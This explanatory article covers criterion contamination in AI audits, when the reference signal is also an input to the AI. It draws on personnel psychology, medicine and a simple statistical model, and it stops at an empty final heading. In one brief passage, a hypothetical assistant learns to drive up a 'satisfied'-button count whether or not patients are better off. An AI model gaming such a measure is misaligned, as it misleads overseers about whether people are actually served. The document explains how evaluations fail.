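# Criterion contamination in AI audits: when the reference signal is also an input to the AI

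## What does an audit compare, and when is the reference shared with the AI?

Criterion contamination occurs when the standard used to check a measuring instrument reflects something other than what the instrument is meant to measure. Personnel psychologists have written about it since the 1940s. It matters for artificial intelligence because auditors often score an AI system by comparing its outputs with a recorded answer that stands in for the truth. If the system has read that answer, or a signal used to produce it, the two agree partly because they contain the same mistakes, and the system looks more accurate than it is. Few AI papers use the term, though *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (Li, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) does. Most of the relevant work uses other names, such as leakage or benchmark contamination.

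### The wristband

In an invented example, a hospital ward gives each patient a wristband that turns pulse and skin readings into a stress score from 0 to 100. An AI care assistant receives this score, along with whatever the patient has said to it that day, and reports to the nurses how distressed the patient is on a scale from 0 to 10. The hospital hires an auditor to check whether these reports are accurate. The auditor cannot observe distress directly, so she compares the reports with the wristband score, the only number the ward records for every patient. The two agree almost perfectly, and the auditor concludes that the assistant understands its patients.

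The patient's actual distress is the *target*, which is what the audit is meant to find out about. The wristband score is the *reference*, the recorded value that the auditor treats as the truth when scoring the AI. The AI's *inputs*, the data it receives and turns into an output, are the wristband score and the conversation. The wristband score is therefore a *shared signal*, meaning a signal that the AI receives as input and that also serves as the reference or helps produce it.

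Because the case is invented, it is possible to fill in the column that no real auditor has.

| Patient | Actual distress (0–10) | Wristband score (0–100) | Assistant's report (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, frightened before surgery | 8 | 82 | 8 |
| Ben, just back from climbing the stairs | 2 | 68 | 7 |
| Carla, grieving and lying still | 7 | 33 | 3 |
| David, dozing | 1 | 19 | 2 |

The assistant has divided the wristband score by ten and rounded. It has ignored everything the patients said.

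Auditors usually summarize a table like this with a single number. A common one is the *correlation*, which measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means every point lies on a rising line and 0 means no straight line helps predict one number from the other. The correlation is 0.997 between the assistant's reports and the wristband scores, and 0.35 between the reports and the patients' actual distress.

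The other common choice is the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which auditors use when the reference sorts cases into two groups. It is the chance that the AI scores a randomly picked positive case higher than a randomly picked negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5. Suppose the auditor treats any wristband score above 50 as "stressed". Anna and Ben are then the positive cases, and both have higher reports than Carla and David, so the AUC is 1. But the patients who are really distressed are Anna and Carla. When each of them is compared with Ben and with David, the distressed patient has the higher report in three of the four pairs, because Carla's 3 is lower than Ben's 7. The AUC against actual distress is therefore 0.75.

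The agreement score computed against the reference is the *measured validity*. The same score computed against the target is the *true validity*. An audit reports the measured one, and its readers want the true one. Four hand-picked patients cannot show how large the gap between them usually is, only that near-perfect agreement leaves room for a big one. (Neither statistic would notice if the assistant added two points to every report, by the way, since both look at how the cases line up and not at whether the values match.)

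### What the agreement leaves open

In a second hypothetical ward, the wristband happens to track distress very well, but a second assistant never looks at it. This assistant listens to the patients and judges their distress correctly, so its reports also agree almost perfectly with the wristband scores. An auditor who has only the reports and scores could see the same data from either ward. The auditor can't tell from the agreement alone whether an assistant understands the patients or repeats the wristband scores.

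The assistant that repeats the wristband's score may be right. Its reports are about as accurate as the wristband, which the audit has not tested. The assistant can reasonably read the score, which may well help it, but a problem arises when the auditor uses the same score as the reference. The audit is meant to detect agreement that arises because the report and the reference both follow the patient's distress. In Ben's case, they agree because both follow his pulse, which rose when he climbed the stairs.

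*Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol* (2026) points out that many commercial and research wearable systems merge bodily signals into one continuous "stress score" without separating psychological stress from exertion or recovery after exercise. The same signal can also mean different things in different people and situations, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes about AI agents that try to infer a user's condition.

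An auditor of an AI that tracks mental states has no error-free reference to switch to. *Pulse Focus* (2026), a paper on measuring attention, describes a "ground truth problem" that affects any such AI. Nobody can observe a mental state directly, so developers rely on bodily signals, behaviour or self-report. Bodily signals can't be interpreted without some other label. People answering questionnaires misremember or give the answer they think someone wants. Error rates and response times depend on the person's state, but also on how hard the task was and how much the person cared about it. An auditor who drops the wristband and asks the patients instead gets different errors, but this can still be an improvement if the assistant has not also read the patients' answers.

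Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that most of what people want to know about generative AI is abstract in the same way as distress on the ward, and that abstract concepts have no directly observable labels that everyone accepts. They borrow a four-level scheme from political science. On the ward, the first level is the broad idea of distress, with all its competing meanings. The second is an explicit definition, such as fear or sadness felt during the past hour. The third is an instrument that applies the definition, and the fourth is the resulting measurements. The target is at the second level and the reference is at the fourth. Wallach and colleagues also warn that wide use of a label is no evidence that anybody has validated it, which applies to the wristband.

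Some audits are explicit about what they measure. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026) compares a dataset of generated Korean personas with official statistics, and states that it measures fidelity to those statistics, not whether the statistics themselves are sound. Such fidelity is worth measuring, but the auditor on the ward measured only fidelity to the wristband and then claimed more, writing that the AI "understands its patients".

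### How a signal comes to be shared

On the ward, the sharing is total and easy to spot because the same number is both the AI's input and the reference. Sharing is usually less obvious. In what Li and colleagues call a "Mirror" evaluation, a language model reads a person's answers in a structured interview about depression and predicts the depression score that comes from the same interview. The model isn't given the score, but it reads the answers the score is based on. If the person played down their symptoms that day, both the prediction and the recorded score will be too low. In the "Non-Mirror" condition, the model reads a separate interview about the person's life history, while the score still comes from the diagnostic interview.

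A reference can also be partly shared with the AI. *Real-Time Stress Monitoring, Detection, and Management in College Students* (2025) describes an Apple Watch app in which an algorithm detects possible moments of stress from the heart rate and the wearer then confirms them. Confirmed detections are labelled as stress. The labels include the wearer's judgement, but the heart rate data helped determine which moments the wearer judged. If an auditor used these labels to score an AI that reads the same heart rate, the reference would depend partly on the AI's own input.

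Deleting the labelled answer from an AI's input can leave the same information elsewhere in the input. *VitalAgent* (2026) tests an AI agent that monitors wearable health data and decides whether to alert the user. It compares the agent with other methods under two sets of conditions. In the first, it removes the annotation labels from the records those methods receive but keeps the numerical fields, which can include a value equivalent to the answer. In the second, it also replaces any such value with one computed from the raw signal.

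Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, build a separation of this kind into their definition of an audit. They ask whether an AI's symbols really refer to things, and they divide what an audit involves into two levels. The agent level holds what the system does and how it came to do it. The auditor level holds the standard, the measure of discrepancy and the choice of test items. They require that nothing at the agent level depend on the auditor's standard, which comes in only when the auditor works out the result. On the ward, the standard comes in much earlier, with every wristband reading. Quigley and Maynard also concede that a declared standard may be the wrong one, since writing it down lets other people inspect it and try alternatives but does not justify it.

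### Faithfulness and alignment

An auditor who finds near-perfect agreement may well call the assistant "faithful". The word has at least three meanings in AI, and the wristband audit supports using it in only one of those senses.

*Faithfulness to a source* means that a statement matches the text or record it is supposed to represent. If the assistant writes "wristband score 82" and the wristband reads 82, the statement is faithful. Here the auditor wants to know about the source itself, so comparing the output with the input is the right test.

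An explanation has *faithfulness to the AI's own reasoning* if it accurately represents the reasoning that led to the model's output. This is the usual definition, and *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) uses it. Suppose the assistant says it rated Anna's distress at 8 because her voice was shaking, when it actually divided 82 by ten. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The AI's actual reasoning is also hidden, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers judge faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. The 2023 paper argues that existing tests only check whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another.

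*Faithfulness to a person* means getting the person's state or wishes right. The assistant's report on Carla is badly unfaithful in this sense, although it is faithful to the wristband. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, uses the word in a related sense when it lists "faithfulness to human intent" among the values that should guide the company's models.

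*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that many researchers confuse faithfulness to the user's input with faithfulness to the model's reasoning. The auditor on the ward makes a different mistake. The numbers show that the assistant relays the wristband's information accurately, but the auditor presents them as evidence about the patients.

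*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI's behaviour serves the aims or interests it is meant to serve. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it in terms of human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Faithfulness to a source or to the AI's own reasoning concerns a statement's accuracy, and an assistant can be accurate in both ways while doing harm. It could quote the wristband correctly, explain honestly how it reached its rating and judge Carla's grief accurately, then use what it knows to sell her something when she is least able to refuse. Faithfulness to a person's wishes is closer to alignment, and OpenAI's phrase, which is about how models should behave, is closer still. But an AI can know a person's wishes without acting on them, and wishes can conflict with interests, as when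 a patient wants the nurses to hear that all is well when it is not.

An audit of alignment can go wrong in the same way as the audit of distress. Suppose the hospital measures whether the assistant serves patients' interests by counting how often they press a "satisfied" button, and the assistant sees every press. If it learns what gets patients to press the button, the count will go up whether or not they are better off.

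### Two faults that look similar

A shared reference is easy to confuse with an inaccurate one. An assistant with perfect judgement and no access to the wristband would report 8, 2, 7 and 1 for the four patients. These reports are all correct, but their correlation with the wristband scores is only 0.43 because they do not repeat the wristband's errors. The assistant that divides by ten does repeat them, and its correlation with the same faulty scores is 0.997. An inaccurate reference can therefore make an audit underrate or overrate an AI, depending on whether the AI's errors correlate with the reference's.

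*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses a reference that is inaccurate but not shared with the AI. An automated evaluator classifies each response as safe or unsafe, and the benchmark's documentation lists the evaluator's mistakes among the major sources of uncertainty in the scores. The designers tuned the evaluator to let few unsafe responses through, so it wrongly flags many safe ones and makes systems look worse than they are. But these mistakes were not in the system's input, because the evaluator makes them after the system has responded.

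The other fault is memorisation. AI researchers generally use "data contamination" to describe a model having trained on the questions that later test it. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare it to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key. The score on the ward is equally uninformative. But an answer key is normally correct, so the student who memorised it gives true answers, and the doubt is about how that student would do on a new exam. On the ward, the doubt is about the current patient, because if the wristband is wrong, the assistant will be wrong too.

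The remedy also differs. The standard defence against memorised questions is a private test set that the model has never seen. Angulo and colleagues argue that even for ordinary benchmarks this blocks only one of five routes by which answers reach the model. On the ward it would block none, because even patients admitted that morning, about whom no training data exist, would be wearing wristbands.

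## What does personnel psychology mean by a contaminated criterion?

Employers who test job applicants want to know whether the people who score well will do the job well. Personnel psychologists find out with a *validation study*. They record the test scores, measure how well each person is doing after some time in the job, and calculate the correlation between the two. The test score is the *predictor*. The measure of success at work, often a supervisor's rating, is the *criterion*. In an AI audit, the AI's output corresponds to the predictor and the reference to the criterion.

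The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a report on measuring job performance in the US armed forces, illustrates this with 400 imaginary people. Of the 100 with low test scores, 47 perform unacceptably, compared with 2 of the 100 with high scores. The correlation between test scores and performance is 0.40, which would not be unusual in a real validation study. So a test can be quite useful to an employer even if its agreement with job performance is far from the almost perfect agreement in the wristband audit.

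Validation studies differ in when the psychologists collect the data and who sees the scores. Schmitt and colleagues (1984) describe three designs. In a *concurrent* study, people who already hold the job take the test. In a *purely predictive* study, applicants take it and the employer hires without looking at the results. In the third design, which is very common, the employer uses the scores to decide whom to hire and later validates the test on those same people. This tends to lower the correlation, because the comparison leaves out applicants who scored too poorly to be hired. Somebody in the company has also seen the scores and may talk to the supervisors.

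### The supervisor who has seen the score

*Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, gives the standard example of contamination. A supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a test of critical reasoning, and then rates how well that employee makes decisions. Knowing the score may affect the rating at least as much as the employee's actual ability does. A psychologist who then correlates the test scores with the ratings is partly correlating the scores with themselves.

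The remedy predates the term "criterion contamination". In *Procedures in Employment Psychology*, Bingham and Freyd (1926) told investigators to collect ratings from people who did not know which tests the study would use. They warned that raters who knew would tend to judge how well the worker would do on the tests instead of on the job. Li and colleagues cite a 1941 article by Bellows and a 1965 one by Goldberg for the term.

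Psychologists use "contaminated criterion" in a narrow and a broad sense. The glossary of the textbook *Psychological Testing and Assessment* defines it narrowly, as a criterion that is itself based at least partly on the predictor. The supervisor's case fits this definition. The National Research Council uses the broad sense, in which a criterion is contaminated if it reflects anything other than the performance it is supposed to measure. If an examiner watches soldiers carry out a task and marks some of them down for their appearance, the marks are contaminated in the broad sense, even if the examiner doesn't know about the test.

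### The goal and the measure

The broad definition only makes sense if there is something the criterion ought to measure. Robert Thorndike called this the *ultimate criterion* and defined it in 1949 as "the complete final goal of a particular type of selection or training" (quoted by the National Research Council). It corresponds to the target of an AI audit. The *actual criterion*, the measure researchers can obtain, corresponds to the reference.

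Thorndike (1947) had already worked out most of this in *Problems and Techniques*, the published account of the wartime research. The ultimate criterion for a bombardier might be to drop every bomb on the designated target in combat. Researchers could rarely measure anything close to that. Combat records arrived late in the war and were incomplete, so the psychologists relied mostly on whether a man had graduated from training, or on grades and ratings. Thorndike counted even a superior officer's rating from a combat theatre as an intermediate criterion, because the Air Forces cared about how well the man performed, not how somebody would rate him.

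He also warned that a vocabulary test might predict grades in gunnery school quite well but be useless for choosing good combat gunners. Because it predicted the grades, it would look to the researchers like a successful selection test.

According to Thorndike, psychologists without access to the ultimate criterion had to judge by reasoning whether an available measure was relevant. They could also correlate the available measures with one another, and he thought that strong agreement made each of them easier to defend. This helps, but two measures can agree because the same irrelevant factor affects both. Grades from two courses that both rely on written exams would probably agree whether or not either had much to do with shooting.

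### Four kinds of bias

Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, complained that psychologists insisted on validating their tests but put little effort into working out how to construct a criterion. They named Bellows among the few who had dealt with the question. They classified criterion bias into four kinds, and SIOP still teaches this classification. The examples below all concern a gunner on a wartime bomber. The first two draw on Thorndike's remarks about gunners, and the other two are invented.

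| Bias | What is wrong with the criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion deficiency | It leaves out part of the job | The score counts hits but ignores whether the gunner works with the crew to identify and choose targets |
| Criterion contamination | It includes something that is not part of the job | Written exams count towards the gunner's grade, so a large vocabulary raises it |
| Criterion scale unit bias | Equal steps on the scale are unequal steps in performance | On a scale of 1 to 5, going from 1 to 2 turns a dangerous gunner into a usable one, while going from 4 to 5 makes little difference |
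| Criterion distortion | It combines the parts of the job with the wrong weights | The final mark gives kit inspection the same weight as shooting |

A single criterion can have several of these faults, and the wristband from the hospital ward has at least two. Ben's score is too high because he has just climbed the stairs, which is contamination. Carla's is too low because the wristband does not detect grief in someone lying still, which is deficiency.

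Neither fault affects all predictors equally. The National Research Council repeats psychologist Lee Cronbach's warning that a faulty criterion can make one predictor look better and another look worse. Gunnery grades that depend on written exams would make a vocabulary test look more predictive of gunnery skill than it is, and might make a test of hand-eye coordination look less predictive. An employer choosing between these tests could pick the wrong one, even if both correlations came from a large and careful study.

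### When contamination raises validity and when it lowers it

Brogden and Taylor's most important point for an auditor is that contamination does the most harm when it correlates with the predictor. In an invented example, four call centre workers took a test before they started, and their actual performance is known. One supervisor has seen the test scores and rates each person at the average of their actual performance and a tenth of their test score. Another has not seen the scores but is influenced by the shift people work. She rates Erin and Hugo, who work days, two points too high, and the other two, who work nights, two points too low.

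| Employee | Actual performance (1–10) | Test score (0–100) | Rating by the supervisor who saw the scores | Rating by the supervisor influenced by shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erin | 8 | 60 | 7 | 10 |
| Farid | 6 | 80 | 7 | 4 |
| Grace | 4 | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| Hugo | 2 | 60 | 4 | 4 |

The correlation between the test and actual performance, the true validity, is 0.32. The test correlates at 0.71 with the ratings of the supervisor who saw the scores, and at 0.24 with the ratings of the supervisor influenced by shifts. The last correlation is below the true validity because shift is unrelated to both test score and performance in this group, so it only adds noise to the ratings.

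The supervisor who saw the scores is the better judge of the employees. Her ratings correlate 0.89 with their actual performance, and her colleague's correlate 0.75. An employer deciding whom to promote should use her ratings. But they would badly mislead an employer deciding whether to keep using the test, more than her colleague's would. An auditor choosing a reference therefore has to consider both its accuracy and whether it makes the same errors as the system under audit.

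Thorndike distinguished random from systematic error in much the same way. Random error in a criterion can only weaken relationships, and a larger sample helps researchers detect them anyway. Systematic error can produce a relationship that has nothing to do with the goal, and testing more people would only make researchers more confident in it.

He added that the same fault can do either, depending on the study. Some flying schools failed more student pilots than others. If men with high and low test scores were spread randomly over the schools, this difference in failure rates only weakened the observed link between test scores and graduation. But if a researcher wanted to compare two training methods, and each school used a different one, the strictness of the school would look like an effect of the training.

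### What goes into a supervisor's rating

Supervisors' ratings are a noisy criterion even when no supervisor has seen the test scores. When two supervisors rate the same employee, their ratings correlate at only about 0.52, by the estimate most researchers use. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, analysed ratings from two samples of 392 and 342 employees. More than 49% of the variation in the ratings was associated with the particular rater. Differences between aspects of performance, such as teamwork and communication, accounted for 1% to 11%.

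Researchers disagree about how much of that rater variation is error. Frank Schmidt and his colleagues treated all of it as error. Kevin Murphy and Richard DeShon objected that two supervisors may disagree and both be right, because one may see an employee dealing with clients while the other sees the same person managing deliveries. Jackson and colleagues think the variation is partly error and partly valid disagreement, and show that the ratings would look considerably more reliable if even a moderate share of the disagreement were valid. SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), which the American Psychological Association approved as an authoritative guide to employment testing, lists Murphy and DeShon's paper among its references.

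For an ordinary employment test, all this should lower measured validity. *Selection Tests Work Better Than We Think They Do* points out that applicants have not yet met their raters, so a test can hardly predict how a particular rater will see them. By the same reasoning, if a predictor does match one rater's quirks, somebody should ask how information about that rater got into it.

But some of what supervisors add to their ratings does correlate with test scores. Lefkowitz and Battista (1995), in *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation*, looked for four possible sources of contamination in a predictive validation study. Supervisors rated new employees after one month and again after five.

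- How much the supervisor liked the employee had a very large association with the ratings, separately from the employee's ability.
- The supervisor's expectations about the employee's qualifications correlated with the ratings at one month but not at five.
- Shared ethnicity made no difference at one month. By five months, supervisors were giving significantly higher ratings to employees of their own ethnic group.
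- Lefkowitz and Battista found no evidence of bias by sex.

An employer who waited five months for the supervisors' first expectations to wear off would therefore still have collected biased ratings, because a new bias had appeared by then.

When Lefkowitz and Battista statistically controlled for these influences, their estimates of the test's validity fell substantially. This suggests that the employees who benefited from the supervisors' biases also tended to have higher test scores. If the biases had been unrelated to the test, like the shifts at the call centre, removing them would have raised the estimates.

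The lower estimate may understate the true validity. Supervisors may like people partly because they are good at their work, in ways that a measure of ability does not capture. If so, a researcher who removes the effect of liking removes some real validity along with the inflation. Lefkowitz and Battista describe the inflation of test validities as "possible". Settling how much of it was spurious would require a measure of performance that did not depend on the supervisors' opinions.

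### Keeping the scores away from the raters

The main remedy is for the psychologist running the study to keep the test scores sealed until the supervisors have handed in their ratings. Done strictly, this is the purely predictive design, and it is expensive because the employer must hire some people it would have rejected based on their scores. A cheaper version lets the personnel office use the scores for hiring but keeps them from the supervisors. This is weaker because the supervisors can still work out that everyone they were sent scored reasonably well.

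The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978, similarly tell employers to keep test scores out of the judgements they use as criteria. The guidelines may soon be withdrawn. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed rescinding its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices that inadvertently discriminate, a description that fits the Uniform Guidelines.

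Hiding the test scores from supervisors prevents only one kind of contamination. It doesn't help if a supervisor favours confident people and confident people also happen to do well on the test. For this reason psychologists also recommend using several criteria. Bingham and Freyd advised correlating the test with each criterion separately, because a test may predict one kind of success and not another, and an average would hide the difference. SIOP also recommends multiple criteria when psychologists evaluate programmes to improve an organisation. The criteria need to have different sources of error, though, because ratings from two supervisors who have both seen the test scores are hardly better than ratings from one.

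An objective record can keep human judgement from contaminating a criterion, but the record may be unreliable. Thorndike and his colleagues tried to find objective criteria for every aircrew job. In one experiment they photographed where student bombardiers' bombs fell. No supervisor's opinion could contaminate the photographs, but they contained very little information about the bombardiers and were too unreliable to be of much use. When the researchers compared one set of a man's bombs with another set of his, in five different ways, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.18. The weather, the equipment and the rest of the crew all affected where a bomb landed.

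### Incorporation bias in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem, which they call *incorporation bias*, when the diagnostic test they are evaluating helps determine the diagnosis it is compared with. Suppose a hospital wants to know how well a new blood test detects heart failure, and asks a panel of doctors to decide from the patients' full records who had it. If the records include the blood test result, the panel will agree with the test more often than it should.

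If a doctor merely knows the blood result while interpreting a heart scan, the problem is slightly different, and medical researchers usually call it *review bias*. This is closer to the case of the supervisor who has seen the score. The remedy in both cases is *blinding*, which means that whoever makes the reference diagnosis does not know the test result.

### How far the analogy with AI goes

In the classic case, information passes from the predictor to the criterion. An employee takes a test, and the result influences the supervisor's rating. On the ward, information passed from the criterion to the predictor, because the assistant turned the wristband's score into a report. By the narrow textbook definition, the wristband score is not contaminated, since the wristband doesn't use the assistant's reports.

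The broad definition does fit, because the wristband score would include the effects of climbing stairs even if no AI read it. The AI has not made the reference any worse. But because the AI copies the wristband's errors, contamination that would have lowered its audit result now raises it.

Clinical psychologists had already extended the concept in this direction before anyone applied it to language models, and Li and colleagues quote two of their papers. John Hunsley and Gregory Meyer warned in 2003 that a predictor will look too accurate if the diagnosis used as the criterion comes from the same source of information. Howard Garb had written in 2000 that if a statistical formula makes its prediction from a patient's history, interview and observation data, the criterion must not rest on that same data. Such a formula resembles an AI system more closely than a supervisor does. In these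 cases, the criterion can be contaminated even if neither the prediction nor the criterion influences the other, because both are based on the same information.

A correlation is the same whichever list of numbers came first, so it rises both when the supervisor copies the test and when the assistant copies the wristband. The distinction between shared and unrelated errors therefore applies unchanged to AI audits, as does the advice to use several criteria with different weaknesses. *Study of the Literature on Criteria* (1952), a US Army review from the Adjutant General's Office, records a scale that sorts criteria by how independent they are of the measure being validated. An outside standard is at one end, other tests are in the middle, and the test's own score is at the other end, close to where the wristband audit belongs.

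The remedy for contamination is different in an AI audit. In an employment study, the researcher can hide the test scores from the supervisor without changing the test or making the study less realistic. Hiding the assistant's reports from everyone at the hospital would not have helped, because the wristband score was not based on them. The auditor has to keep the reference, here the wristband score, away from the AI, and this can change the system she is auditing. Without that score, the assistant is no longer the one the nurses use, and it might well be worse.

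Personnel psychologists also get some protection from the order of events, because a test that an applicant took in January cannot contain a rating that a supervisor wrote in June. An AI system that receives new data all day has no such protection unless somebody builds it in. There is also little reason to expect the effect to fade in an AI system, since the assistant that divides by ten will keep doing so. In Lefkowitz and Battista's study, the supervisors' expectations no longer showed up in their ratings after five months, presumably because they had watched the employees work.

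The older literature also recognised, but did not solve, the problem that a criterion may be no better than the test it is used to judge. Thorndike mentions a gunnery sighting test that some observers thought was as close to combat as anything in the training programme. He considered it rather futile to "validate" such a test against training grades, when it was no longer obvious which should be used to judge the other. An AI that combines a wristband score with a long conversation may be in the same position, so when its result differs from the wristband score, the AI's result may be the correct one.

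Besides Li and colleagues, Xiao has applied the term to AI, and gave it a formal definition in 2026.

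## How does a shared signal raise the measured score?

The example of the four patients on the ward showed that a shared signal can create a large gap between measured and true validity. We need a statistical model to show what the size of that gap depends on, and a simple one with a few lines of algebra is enough.

Let T be a patient's actual distress, the target. Its *variance*, a measure of how widely values spread around their average, is 1. The wristband score, the reference, is R = T + E, where E is the wristband's error for that patient. E is positive for Ben, who had climbed the stairs, and negative for the grieving Carla. The assistant also has its own evidence from the conversation, T + U, where U is the error in that evidence. U is negative when a patient hides their fear. E and U are independent of T and of each other. Both have variance 1, so the wristband and the conversation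 are equally accurate measures of distress.

A is the assistant's report. The auditor sees A and R for every patient, but never T, E or U. The same notation would work for an audit of alignment, with T as the patient's real interests and R as the record of "satisfied" presses.

### Splitting the agreement in two

The *covariance* of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their own averages. It is positive if they tend to be high for the same patients and zero if they are independent. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives the correlation.

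Covariances add. Since R is T plus E, the covariance between the report and the reference has two parts:

Cov(A, R) = Cov(A, T) + Cov(A, E)

The first term measures how closely the report follows the patient's distress, which is what the auditor wants to know. The second term, which measures how closely the report follows the wristband's errors, is the inflation in the score. The auditor sees only the sum of the two terms.

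Suppose one assistant reports only its own evidence, another copies the wristband, and a third averages the two, so that the third's report is T + E/2 + U/2. That report has variance 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5. Its covariance with R is also 1.5, of which 1 comes from T and ½ from E. The measured validity is therefore 1.5 / √(1.5 × 2) = 0.87, and the true validity is 1 / √1.5 = 0.82.

| Assistant | True validity | Measured against the wristband | Part of that score due to the wristband's errors | Measured against a fresh reference |
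|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only its own evidence | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Copies the wristband | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Averages the two | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

For the last column, suppose a nurse watches each patient for ten minutes without hearing the conversation or seeing the wristband, and writes down a rating. Her errors are as large as the wristband's but unrelated to E and U. Against her ratings, all three scores are too low because her errors weaken every correlation, but they are too low by the same factor, so the assistants are still ranked correctly. In the wristband audit, the copier ranked first, although it is no better than the assistant that ranked last.

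Reading the wristband raised the third assistant's true validity from 0.71 to 0.82, because averaging partly cancels two unrelated errors. It also put half of the wristband's error into the assistant's reports, which accounts for 0.29 of its score of 0.87. A shared signal can improve an AI and inflate its score at once. The mistake was using the wristband as the reference too. If the hospital responded to the inflated score by taking the wristband data away from the assistant, the nurses would get worse reports.

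The damage grows if a developer uses the audit score to improve the assistant. Suppose the developer can choose how much weight the assistant gives to the wristband, with the rest going to the conversation. True validity is highest at equal weights, but the audit score is highest when the wristband gets full weight, so a developer who maximizes the score ends up with an assistant that ignores the conversation. As the wristband's weight rises from one half to three quarters and then to full weight, the audit score rises to 0.97 and then 1.00, while true validity falls to 0.78 and then 0.71.

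### Inflation against attenuation

A contaminated audit can still report a score at or below the true validity. Errors in the reference weaken the correlation, an effect called *attenuation* that Charles Spearman described in 1904, and this can offset the increase from the shared signal. In the model, the audit overstates an assistant's validity only when Cov(A, E) is more than 0.41 times Cov(A, T). An assistant that gives the wristband a weight of 41% scores 0.81, which equals its true validity. With a weight of 25%, it scores 0.69, below its true validity of 0.78, but the audit still gives it an advantage over an assistant that does not read the wristband.

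*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) describes the same opposing effects in laboratory measurements. When two substances are measured in the same blood samples, an error in preparing a sample can raise both readings. The paper's formula adds a term for this shared error to the true correlation, then shrinks the total to account for all the noise. Without shared error, it reduces to Spearman's formula. The two effects can cancel exactly, but Saccenti and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice.

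The shrinkage is proportional to the strength of the true relationship, but the added term does not depend on it. Shared error therefore raises the measured correlation most when the true relationship is weakest, so an AI with little insight of its own can gain the most from a shared reference. The formula also supports Thorndike's warning about larger samples, because it gives the value that the correlation approaches as the sample grows.

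Shared errors can also lower the measured score. *Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data* (2007) points out that correlated errors spuriously raise a correlation if they run in the same direction as the true relationship and lower it if they run the other way. If an assistant overcorrects for the wristband's overreaction to exercise, it will underrate the patients whom the wristband overrates, and the audit will score it lower than if the two sets of errors were unrelated.

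### Separate errors

The inflation disappears if the AI's output carries no information about the reference's errors once the target is fixed. This condition, *separate errors*, is written A ⊥ R | T, meaning that the AI's output (A) and the reference (R) are independent among cases with the same value of the target (T).

Ben and David, two patients on the ward, are almost equally calm, with actual distress of 2 and 1, but their wristband scores are 68 and 19. The assistant that divides the wristband score by ten reports 7 and 2. Among patients in nearly the same state, it reports more distress when the wristband score is too high, so its errors are not independent of the wristband's.

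The words "once the target is fixed" are necessary because a reference's errors often depend on the target. A wristband might underrate everyone who is severely distressed, simply because its scale runs out. Any assistant that recognises severe distress would then produce high reports exactly where the wristband's error is most negative, without having read the wristband at all. Comparing only patients who are equally distressed removes this innocent connection. (The model avoids the complication by making E independent of T.)

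When the assistant's errors are separate from the reference's, the measured validity in the model is the true validity multiplied by the reference's correlation with the target. For the wristband that correlation is 0.71, so even a perfect assistant that never read the wristband could not score above 0.71. An auditor who knew how noisy the wristband was would have reason to distrust a score of 1.00.

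Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, state the same condition for evaluations in which one language model judges another's answers and people check the judge. The judge's verdict and the human label must be independent, given whether the answer is correct. If nobody corrects for the labellers' mistakes, the evaluation measures agreement with the labellers instead of correctness.

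The condition works in much the same way when the AI sorts cases into two classes. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, notes that a classifier commonly looks worse than it is when its errors and the reference's are independent, and better when they are strongly correlated. He simulated a classifier with the skill of a coin toss and a reference that was wrong in 30% of cases, all of them cases that the classifier also got wrong. If the two classes are equally common, the classifier is right in 50% of cases, and the reference agrees with it in all of them. Both make the same error in another 30%, so a worthless classifier agrees with the reference 80% of the time. Foody adds that auditors often cannot assume independent errors, especially if the classifier and the reference rest on the same phenomenon or process.

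Even a small correlation between the errors U and E raises the measured score. If they correlate at c, the assistant that uses only its own evidence still has a true validity of 0.71, but its score against the wristband becomes (1 + c)/2. A correlation of 0.3 raises the score from 0.50 to 0.65, and a correlation of 0.6 raises it to 0.80. *Measured or Real?* (2026), a paper on measurements that researchers extract from AI models, simulates pairs of scores that share errors because they come from the same training or sampling run. With a true correlation of 0.7 and scores averaged over two runs, error correlations of 0.3 and 0.6 raise the estimate by 0.15 and 0.29.

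Nutrition researchers face this problem when they check food questionnaires against another record of what people ate, since someone who forgets snacks on one form may well forget them on the other. Simulations in *Combining biomarker and self-reported dietary intake data* (2019) produced a detectable overestimate of the questionnaire's validity when the correlation between its errors and those of the reference was only 0.1. The analysis also used a biomarker as a third measurement, but this did not remove the overestimate.

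### Three routes to a shared error

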